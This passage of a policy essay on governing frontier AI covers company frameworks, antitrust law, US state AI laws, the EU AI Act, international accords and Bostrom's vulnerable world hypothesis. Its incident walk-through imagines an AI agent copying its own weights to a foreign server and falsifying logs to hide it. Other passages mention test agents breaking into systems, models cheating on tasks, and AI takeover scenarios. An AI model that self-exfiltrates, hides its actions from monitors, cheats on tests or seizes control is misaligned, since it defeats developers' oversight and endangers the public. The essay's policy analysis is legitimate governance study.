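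6. **Cheap ways to settle disputes.** There is nothing like Valencia's water court. OpenAI and Anthropic argued about perplexity in blog posts, and Google's quarrel with the parliamentarians simply ended. A shared limit would raise many such questions. Does a model trained by a new method count, and who decides?

7. **Freedom to organise.** Companies may form associations, but competition law restricts what those associations can do, and it restricts penalties most of all.

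8. **Small bodies working inside larger ones.** The company frameworks and the Forum form two levels, and governments are a third. The levels barely connect, because the Forum can't overrule a member's framework. Pachocki said in September that he wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce, according to Mink, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

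The companies have once tried peer inspection similar to that used by nuclear operators. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results, though neither company was required to change anything in response. Anthropic found two OpenAI models more likely than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

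Earlier that August, Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, except for safety tests, because OpenAI had allegedly broken its terms of use. This showed that one AI company can punish another, although the dispute was commercial.

Outsiders can do some monitoring without an invitation from AI companies. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about detecting AI systems that have escaped human control. They recommend collecting users' published conversations with AI systems and watching for unexpected network connections. But much of the most informative evidence, such as a company's internal logs, is private. They think the most useful step would be steady funding for monitors outside the industry.

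### What competition law allows

Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share information directly, even about safety research, and concludes that they need a third-party intermediary. A joint limit on capabilities is riskier still, because American law treats agreements between competitors to hold back their products with great suspicion.

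Good intentions are a weak defence for competitors whose agreement violates US antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1978 without considering whether the argument was true. It held that if competition is too dangerous in some trade, Congress has to make the exception.

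Penalties are even harder to defend. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America tried to stop manufacturers from copying its members' dresses. It had written rules, inspectors who visited shops, tribunals for disputes and fines for members who disobeyed. Its members also refused to supply shops that sold copies. This system followed most of Ostrom's principles. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled it illegal, partly because the guild had set itself up as a private government.

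European law is somewhat more flexible. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, because the energy savings outweighed the loss of choice. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. A pact on AI capabilities would limit what a product can do, as the carmakers' deal did, but its purpose would be more like that of the washing-machine agreement.

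Companies have some legally safer options. American officials said in 2014 that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law if properly designed. In 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. Companies can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a plan in advance. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, each company could adopt the limits individually, which is legally safer than a contract. But nobody could then sue a company that abandoned the limits, and the ability to sue was most of what made West Basin's agreement work. Companies would probably need a law permitting such an agreement before they could enforce it.

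### Private inspectors with public approval

Ball proposes a way around several of these problems. The government would authorise private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a high standard of care, and developers could choose whether to apply. Certified developers could not be sued for harm their customers caused by misusing their models. The government could approve any number of certifiers, which would compete on cost and methods.

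Ball's main reason is the speed of AI development. Rules written for a particular kind of model go out of date quickly, as older definitions did when developers began to improve models mainly through reinforcement learning. He would therefore have certifiers examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Several competing certifiers could try different methods, as Ostrom hoped cities would do with climate policy, and one certifier's mistake would not become the rule for every company. Certifiers could also pass safety information between companies that may not share it directly.

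Ball's proposal is a polycentric arrangement with a backing authority, and it would probably improve ordinary practice a lot. Its weakness is that developers choose their certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. The proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to win business, and the government would have some control through its power to authorise them. But officials would have to notice that a certifier had become too lenient before an accident revealed it.

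The reward, protection from lawsuits over misuse, is valuable to a company that worries about criminals using its model, but much less so to one whose model might cause harm without any customer misusing it. Lawsuits are also a poor deterrent against risking a disaster that would bankrupt the company many times over, because a company can't lose more than it has. Ball does not claim to solve this. He writes that governance should aim for "a modicum of order", since complete control over AI development is not achievable.

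### When the rules become expensive

Critics argue that companies follow voluntary rules when doing so is easy but drop them when compliance matters. *Measuring is not enough anymore*, another forum essay, compares AI risk to a tragedy of the commons, in which AI companies and their investors take the profits while everyone else bears the danger.

A hypothetical example shows how much larger the public's expected loss can be than the company's. Suppose that skipping three months of safety tests earns a company $2 billion and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident. The accident would wipe out the company, worth $500 billion, and do $50 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is $0.5 billion, less than it earns by skipping the tests, while everyone else's is $50 billion. An executive who cares only about the company would therefore skip the tests, even if they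 sincerely fear the accident. Waiting protects the public less if a rival is about to take the same risk.

The record since 2023 partly supports the critics. Companies have added filters, tested their models and published reports, which are small burdens compared with falling behind their rivals. Anthropic's promise to stop even if its rivals continued would have been a far greater burden, and the company dropped the promise before ever having to act on it. The pauses of late 2026 are the main evidence on the other side, but they lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself argues that shared rules are necessary to keep careful companies from falling behind. Stanciuc reports that Altman has also said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, which is in tension with the right that OpenAI reserved in 2025.

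Voluntary rules also leave each company free to be less careful than the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that testers give several AI models the same tasks and count how often each model cheats. One company's model cheats in 1% of runs. A second company's best model cheats in 8%, and its cheaper model in 64%.

The second company's two models differ by a factor of eight in how often they cheat, although both fall under the same framework, so a customer could learn little about either from a company-wide certificate. Cheating on a test task is much less serious than a catastrophe, though, and a model that often cheats may be too weak to do much damage. Better models still reduce harms that add up, such as everyday fraud or faulty code, because every user who switches to one lowers the total. But if any one model could cause a catastrophe, the first company's 1% cheating rate doesn't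 make the other models safer, and the first company can't make the second join an agreement.

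## Governments and AI: overlapping laws, accords and international bodies

Governments can make a developer follow rules it never agreed to, which no AI company can do to a rival. The EU and three American states have passed laws that bind developers of the most capable models. The White House, Britain and China have instead proposed or signed agreements that carry no penalties.

### Laws with penalties

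The three state laws follow one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Each covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU AI Act's threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models is a tenth of that, 10²⁵ calculations, and the Act applies to any company that offers such a model in Europe.

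| | In force | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside audit | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | not required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours | every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | "without undue delay" | not required by the act itself | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

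AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the Californian bill. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a model. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the dangers from models they use internally. The attorney general can sue a company that hides an incident, misleads the public about its safety measures or breaks its framework.

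SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but leaves the company to decide what to promise. Courts in the Los Angeles basins similarly enforced bargains that the water users had written. A water user could not change the bargain alone, but an AI company can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent it. SB 53 also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, because a precise promise is easier to break.

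The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses much of the same wording. It adds a register of large developers, who pay for the office that supervises them. An unregistered developer owes $1,000 a day, a small sum for a company of that size. The legislature had passed a stronger law in 2025 that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. The fines were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and earlier drafts also required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

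Illinois brought the audits back and became the first state to require them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has complied and how well its internal controls work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

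These rules deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses its auditor, who may hope to be hired again. The auditor's main task is also limited to comparing the developer's conduct with the law and with the developer's own framework, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

Fines could be much larger in the EU than in an American state. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $3 million for a repeated offence in New York and up to $1.5 billion in the EU. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, while none of the state laws lets an official stop a release because the model is dangerous.

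The EU has its own weaknesses. In June 2026, Chatham House, a London think tank, pointed out that the EU had set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' investment that year at $527 billion. Most of the main developers have signed the EU's code of practice on complying with the act, but Chatham House thinks the code is vulnerable to foreign political pressure. It also found that few countries had copied the act.

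### The White House accord

President Trump signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. The White House task force that oversees the accord adopted a charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December, the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines.

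Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

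The accord's auditors should start a year before Illinois's, and the accord includes Meta, whose chief executive had advised Trump against the standards body that Meta's rivals were planning. State law may also give the accord a little legal force that it lacks by itself. California forbids developers to make misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so it could fine a company for falsely claiming to have an independent auditor, though not for openly refusing to hire one.

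### Following one incident through the rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a large San Francisco developer discovers that an AI agent it uses only for internal research has copied its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a rented server abroad. The agent falsified its logs to hide the transfer. Nobody is hurt. Such an event is plausible, since OpenAI's test agents have already broken into another company's systems.

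The company would not have to report the copying alone to the states. Under all three laws, the theft of a model, or the loss of control over one, is reportable only if someone dies or is injured. The falsified logs might be reportable, because the laws cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The company is the first to judge whether this has happened. If it decides it has, it must tell New York and Illinois within 72 hours and California within 15 days.

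Europe's AI Act probably would not apply to a model that the company used only for research and never released. But if the company had put the same model on the European market, the code of practice would require signatories to report the copying within five days, even though nobody was hurt. The European rules would therefore cover a harmless escape by a released model, which the state laws would miss, while the state laws might cover deception by an unreleased one.

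The overlap between the three states adds less protection than it appears to, because all three offices depend on the company's reports. Suppose each office has a 70% chance of recognising a serious danger in a report. If the offices judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. But if the company wrongly decides one time in five that it has nothing to report, the chance that nobody notices rises to about 22%. Adding a fourth state with the same law would hardly lower that figure. INPO and the American nuclear regulator had a similar problem at Davis-Besse, where both relied on the plant's own records. Employees who report the company could give the offices another source of information, and California and Illinois protect employees who do so.

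Even if the company reports promptly, none of the state laws lets the office that receives the report order the agent shut down, and nobody has the job of finding the copy on the foreign server. The reports are confidential, and a rival with the same weakness in its monitoring might learn of it only from an anonymised yearly summary. California's summaries start in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. INPO, by contrast, warns every nuclear operator about faults that could recur elsewhere.

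The rules also come late in a model's life. A developer has to publish its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, so the public and the states may see them only once people are already using it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, make a similar complaint about AI regulation in general. They cite a mapping of AI rules in which most concern deployment and monitoring, after developers have made the main design choices. They also argue that privacy, product-safety and security laws overlap without a shared account of who is responsible for what. They propose treating some AI systems as centres of power alongside people, states and companies, and dividing authority among them all. That could easily make responsibility less clear, because a company might blame its model.

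Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with the risks, and judged users and the general public most exposed to them.

### One template, one set of mistakes

The states' common template saves developers work, but it also makes a flaw in one law likely to appear in all three. Anthropic, for example, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. If that figure includes all the later training that the state laws also count, those models fall outside the definition of a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois. The EU act has a lower threshold and could still cover them.

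The three laws also define catastrophe the same way, as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A million small frauds committed with a model's help would not qualify, however large the total loss. The laws therefore target sudden disasters, but they rely mainly on reports and small fines, which suit harms that people can correct as they go.

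The states have still varied the template a little. New York adopted much of California's wording but kept the 72-hour reporting deadline from its own earlier version. Illinois has the same deadline and also requires audits. From 2027, California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them, and a new model can appear in less time than a bill takes to pass.

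### Federal override

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act days after President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI, according to The National Law Review. In the order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Congress can override state laws, but a president cannot repeal them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, describes the act as another distinct state standard, in tension with the administration's wish for a single federal law.

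There are good reasons for a single national law. A developer releases the same model in every state, and its failure could harm people in all of them. Federal agencies have weapons scientists and classified intelligence, which a state emergency office lacks. Working through fifty sets of definitions would take time that a company's safety staff could spend better, though so far the differences are small. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect already created a national framework.

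The effect of an override would depend on what replaced the state laws. Congress could set a minimum and let states add to it, which would keep experiments like Illinois's audits. If it set a maximum instead, one weak law would apply everywhere. If Congress cancelled the state laws and left only the White House accord, developers would no longer face the only penalties that American law currently attaches to their safety frameworks.

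As a compromise, all three state laws already let a developer meet the state's reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. New York still requires copies of the reports, and Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it also requires equivalent audits. The accord would probably not qualify in Illinois because it has no requirements. Another bill before the Illinois General Assembly would also have accepted a developer's commitment to the EU's code of practice.

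This is close to the nested arrangement Ostrom described, with authorities at several levels recognising one another's work. But it stops at the state level. California and Illinois forbid their cities to regulate frontier models, for much the same reasons the White House gives for wanting to override the states.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Ostrom's seventh principle is that governments accept people's right to make their own rules. In 2026 a dispute over military use of Anthropic's model Claude tested how far this applies to an AI company. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unreliable suppliers out of defence work.

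Two federal courts reached opposite results on closely related designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

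The government has a serious argument. A company that can change how a model behaves could make it refuse an order during a military operation, whatever the company's motives. Elected officials answer to voters for how the country fights, and Congress and the courts already set limits on surveillance. If every supplier added its own conditions, the army's software might work only in wars that its suppliers approved of.

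However, the Pentagon could have bought another company's model without designating Anthropic a risk. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the dispute coming to a head, and said the agreement included similar limits. Punishing a supplier for stating its conditions also gives other developers a reason to keep theirs weak. Existing laws the government relies on may not anticipate what AI makes possible, such as analysing millions of people's movements from data that anyone can buy.

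The seventh principle fits this case only loosely. The villagers of Törbel made rules for their own use of a shared pasture. Anthropic alone set conditions on what a customer could do, and the customer was the body responsible for national defence. Ostrom's cases give little reason to think a government should accept such conditions without question.

The dispute does show that the American government has a conflict of interest, because it wants to restrain AI developers and also to buy their most powerful products. The judges in Los Angeles could enforce the water users' bargain impartially because they had no use for the water. All three states exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. California can therefore fine a company for dropping a safeguard to please a private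 customer, but perhaps not for dropping it because a Pentagon contract required it.

The courts gave Anthropic a way to challenge the government, as Vincent Ostrom thought a system of divided powers should. But they took months, and a company with less money might have given in.

### Agreements between countries

No court can settle a dispute over AI between the United States and China. In June 2026 Chatham House described their relations on AI as deadlocked. The United States saw no reason to restrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home, and China could not accept a treaty that let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods.

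Since then the two governments have at least begun to talk. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that they would open a channel for AI incidents. After a second summit in November, the US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026), found no such agreement in the written statements. These arrangements include no inspections, and a government that breaks its word risks only losing the other's trust. The incident channel may be more useful than the larger promise about military decisions, because each side can see whether the other answers. The two countries' climate deal of 2014 also grew out of a smaller commitment.

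China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, that any country could join. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the proposed organization with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They gave each one a point apiece for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored each one's priorities by adding its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracting its emphasis on rights and safety.

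| | Breadth of membership, from 0 to 1 | Priorities | Machinery, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's proposed organisation | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

The five researchers, four of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored the Chinese proposal on its stated aims because it had no record to judge. They are frank about its weaknesses. In June 2026 nobody had settled who would pay for it or how it would make decisions, so it bound no one and had nothing to enforce.

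Through the network of AI safety institutes, government research bodies in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States compare ways of testing models. The network can't order a developer to submit or withdraw a model. Britain's institute started with £100 million for two years, which Chatham House says is less than the largest companies spend in a week. China is not a member, so the network's members have no agreed way of comparing test results with Chinese officials.

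Britain wants to bring the two sides together through a "Manchester Compact", which it will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes both the United States and China. So far the compact is a proposal, with no signatories or penalties.

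### Would one central body do better?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp looked for an answer in the history of trade and environmental agreements. They defined centralisation as placing authority over an issue under one global institution, which could have far less power than a world government.

One advantage of a single body is consistency. The Montreal Protocol encouraged manufacturers to replace chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which climate negotiators were trying to limit because they are greenhouse gases. Countries took decades to resolve the contradiction. The World Trade Organization, by contrast, is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. A single body is also cheaper for poor countries, which cannot afford to send experts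 to dozens of meetings.

The main disadvantages of central bodies are that they are slow to create and hard to repair. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38%. A global body might also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because powerful countries can refuse to join. Companies that want to influence the rules have only one institution to lobby. A badly designed central body could also add to one of the dangers it was meant to reduce, an extreme concentration of power. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave this danger more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical precautions.

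When there are many institutions, governments can choose the one most likely to give them what they want. Cihon and colleagues call this forum shopping and think it can help or harm. Campaigners left a slow UN forum to negotiate a ban on landmines elsewhere. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property to bodies that suited them better, despite protests from poorer countries.

Cihon and colleagues also argue that separate institutions are hard to break because they would all have to fail at once. This is true where any one institution can prevent the harm, as when regulators in Brussels find a flaw in a model that regulators in California missed. But some dangers are like the island's sea wall, where protection is only as good as the weakest part, and a developer can cause the catastrophe from whichever country has the weakest rules. Leakage in climate policy is less serious, because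 one lax country adds only its own share of the damage.

They did not choose between the two approaches. They thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than having none. In the meantime, they recommended watching whether the existing institutions contradict one another, cooperate, and fill gaps without being told to.

By those tests, the record in 2026 is mixed. The state laws work well together, with compatible definitions and provision for federal rules. The Pentagon dispute is a clear case of conflict. Some gaps have closed, for example because audits are now required, but nobody is yet responsible for tracing an escaped model across borders.

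A larger survey suggests that adding institutions does not by itself fill the gaps. Geith and colleagues coded more than a hundred bodies in 2025. According to Guey and colleagues' summary, these bodies form a regime complex, as climate institutions do, but are concentrated in Europe and only weakly specialised. Many seem to be writing similar principles, and few can inspect an AI model.

### Does military AI escape the whole system?

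Max (2025) argues in *High vs. Low AGI* that the idea of a regime complex describes only half of AI governance. Regulators, engineers and campaigners deal with commercial AI through overlapping institutions and meet often enough to solve practical problems. Military and intelligence agencies develop AI in secret, judge their rivals by assumed intentions and seldom meet them. Max sees these agencies as belonging to opposing security systems with no shared rules. He expects cooperation on commercial AI and an arms race in military AI to continue side by side, with little effect on each other.

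The laws support the first part of this argument. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws exclude lawful federal activity. A developer may therefore have to report a danger in its commercial model while a military version of the same model falls outside the rules.

Max's prediction that the two worlds can remain separate is less convincing. He bases it on a 2020 study of EU-Russia relations, which found that energy trade had continued through years of political crisis. Most of the gas trade collapsed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The Pentagon dispute also crossed the boundary, because a disagreement about military use led to penalties against a company that mainly serves civilians.

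The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear missiles even while each was preparing to fight the other. They could count missile silos from space, which nobody can do with copies of an AI model. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). The drafters have two years, and governments have not yet decided whether the rules will be binding.

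## Does sudden catastrophe require a single world authority?

Governments can spend years drafting rules if nothing irreparable happens in the meantime. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers technologies that might cause irreparable harm before the rules are finished. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

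An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the bomb. Nobody knew it would be this hard in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough, Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would soon have had the same idea. Governments might have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but probably only after several cities had been destroyed.

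### The semi-anarchic default condition

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

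- States cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have many different motives. Most look after their own interests, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

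Destruction may become too easy. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb at home, even one person in a million willing to use one would be too many. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, most cities might survive, but a pathogen that took the same effort could kill billions.

Powerful governments or companies may also have strong reasons to do something terrible. During the Cold War, neither superpower expected to find all of the other's missile submarines, so neither could be sure of escaping retaliation if it struck first. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to attack before the other did. Bostrom sees a similar danger in a race to build superintelligent AI, where the leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless.

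In a third kind of case, millions of people each do a little damage, as in a version of global warming several times worse than the real one. The last kind is an accident that nobody foresaw. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Scientists had earlier calculated whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and luckily that calculation was correct.

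Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a disaster. Changing people's motives would help only a little, because even one remaining fanatic may be enough to cause a catastrophe. He thinks halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the danger from them by only 5% or 10%. That leaves much stronger policing within states, and global governance strong enough to make every state cooperate.

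He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Global governance is necessary too, because one country that refused to police its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, could endanger everyone else.

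Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. He leaves open whether protection of this kind would be worth the risk of tyranny, and suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous laboratory materials.

The physicist Michael Nielsen takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but also wants to keep most of the benefits of a liberal society. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium dust. Fire is unknown there, and the inhabitants would think it impossible until they understood enough chemistry to start a fire that consumed everything. People on Earth could be equally ignorant of some danger.

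Nielsen also points out that a world's vulnerability depends on more than the laws of physics. For example, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immunity. Vaccines, air filters and secure software can therefore make the world less vulnerable without surveillance. Many independent laboratories can work on such defences, and one success can help everybody, as cheap solar panels did. However, a defence has to be ready before the weapon it protects against.

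### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Bostrom's types differ in who causes the catastrophe and why. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes catastrophes by how they unfold. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event that wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

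Her example of a decisive catastrophe is the familiar story of a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers and factories, each gain makes it better at acquiring more, and nothing can stop it.

The accumulative example takes place in 2040. Fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A society without those earlier problems might have recovered from the same blackout.

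Common AI dangers can be sorted by asking what a single incident could do:

| Danger | How the harm arrives | Chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system takes control from people | One event, perhaps after hidden preparation | None once it has succeeded |
| A small group uses AI to design and release a pathogen | One release | Some if it spreads slowly, little for the worst pathogens |
| A state uses AI to disarm a rival | One attack | None for the loser |
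| AI attacks on power grids | Repeated attacks of growing skill | Good, unless many grids fail together |
| Propaganda and fake evidence | Many small harms | Good while courts and the press still work |
| Job losses and concentrated wealth | Many small harms | Good, but slow |

The methods described earlier, from village fines to carbon markets, suit the last three dangers because people can see the damage and try something else. Bostrom partly agrees. In his scenario of more severe global warming, states can tolerate a few polluters who evade controls, because dangerous emissions take time to build up.

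Kasirzadeh's scenario develops gradually but ends as suddenly as a war, and a regulator that watches only banks or only newspapers could miss how weak the whole society has become. She therefore wants the bodies that watch different sectors to share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole system.

### Five developers and one holdout

The first three dangers in the table raise the harder problem of what a partial agreement can achieve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only five developers can build an AI model capable of causing an irreversible disaster. Each developer has a 2% chance of causing one in any year, or 0.2% if it follows certain safeguards, and the chances are independent. Without safeguards, the chance that all five avoid disaster in a given year is 0.98⁵, so the joint risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%.

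| | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody follows the safeguards | 9.6% | 64% |
| All five follow them | 1.0% | 10% |
| Four follow them, and the fifth stays at 2% | 2.8% | 25% |
| Four follow them, and the fifth races ahead at 10% | 10.7% | 68% |

With one holdout at 2%, the risk is almost three times as high as with full agreement, but less than a third as high as with no agreement. Each developer that joins lowers the yearly risk by about 1.7 percentage points. In this respect the problem is milder than that of the island's sea wall, where water is certain to come in over the lowest stretch.

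The holdout then accounts for most of the remaining risk. Even if the other four eliminated their risk, the total would fall only from 2.8% to 2%. Further negotiation with the holdout would therefore achieve more than stricter rules for the developers that have joined.

The last row shows how an agreement can backfire. The fifth developer might see its rivals slow down, take their customers and skip tests to get further ahead. If its yearly risk rises above about 8.9%, the agreement among the other four makes the world less safe than no agreement would. If the other four respond by racing too, and all five developers reach 10% each, the joint risk is 41%.

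The risk a holdout poses could also fall, because a developer that was cutting corners with rivals close behind may take more care once they slow down. Nobody can say in general which effect is stronger, so a partial agreement should include a way to keep holdouts from profiting. West Basin's contingent contract limited the problem by taking effect only once most users had signed. Governments could refuse to buy from a reckless developer or stop selling it chips.

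A world authority that could compel the fifth developer to follow the safeguards would cut the annual risk to 1.0%. That is 1.8 percentage points lower than if the developer carries on as before, and 9.7 points lower than if it races. Even if every developer complied, the world would still face about a one-in-ten chance of disaster each decade, so better safeguards matter as well as wider membership.

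### When anyone can run the model

The calculation assumes that there will always be five developers. That assumption fails if one of them publishes its model's weights, as some developers already do. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

If each user of such a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster in any year, through malice or carelessness, the yearly chance of at least one disaster would be 0.1% with 1,000 users, 9.5% with 100,000 and 63% with a million. Bostrom notes that as more people become able to take an action independently, the chance that somebody takes it approaches certainty. The American state laws would not help much, because most of their duties fall on very large developers.

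This is an argument against publishing a model that makes disaster easy, not against open weights in general. Publishing less dangerous models lets independent researchers look for faults and means small companies need not depend on a few large ones. It also spreads power, which people who worry about a world sovereign should welcome.

Control also requires more force when more people are involved. Before publication, a rule has to bind only the few developers that could release such a model. Afterwards, governments can still guard some of the materials a criminal would need. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people do not own the machines themselves. But if causing a disaster took only a computer and the published weights, only something like his Panopticon could prevent it. An early, narrow rule could therefore avoid the need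 for a much more oppressive one later.

### Learning without a second attempt

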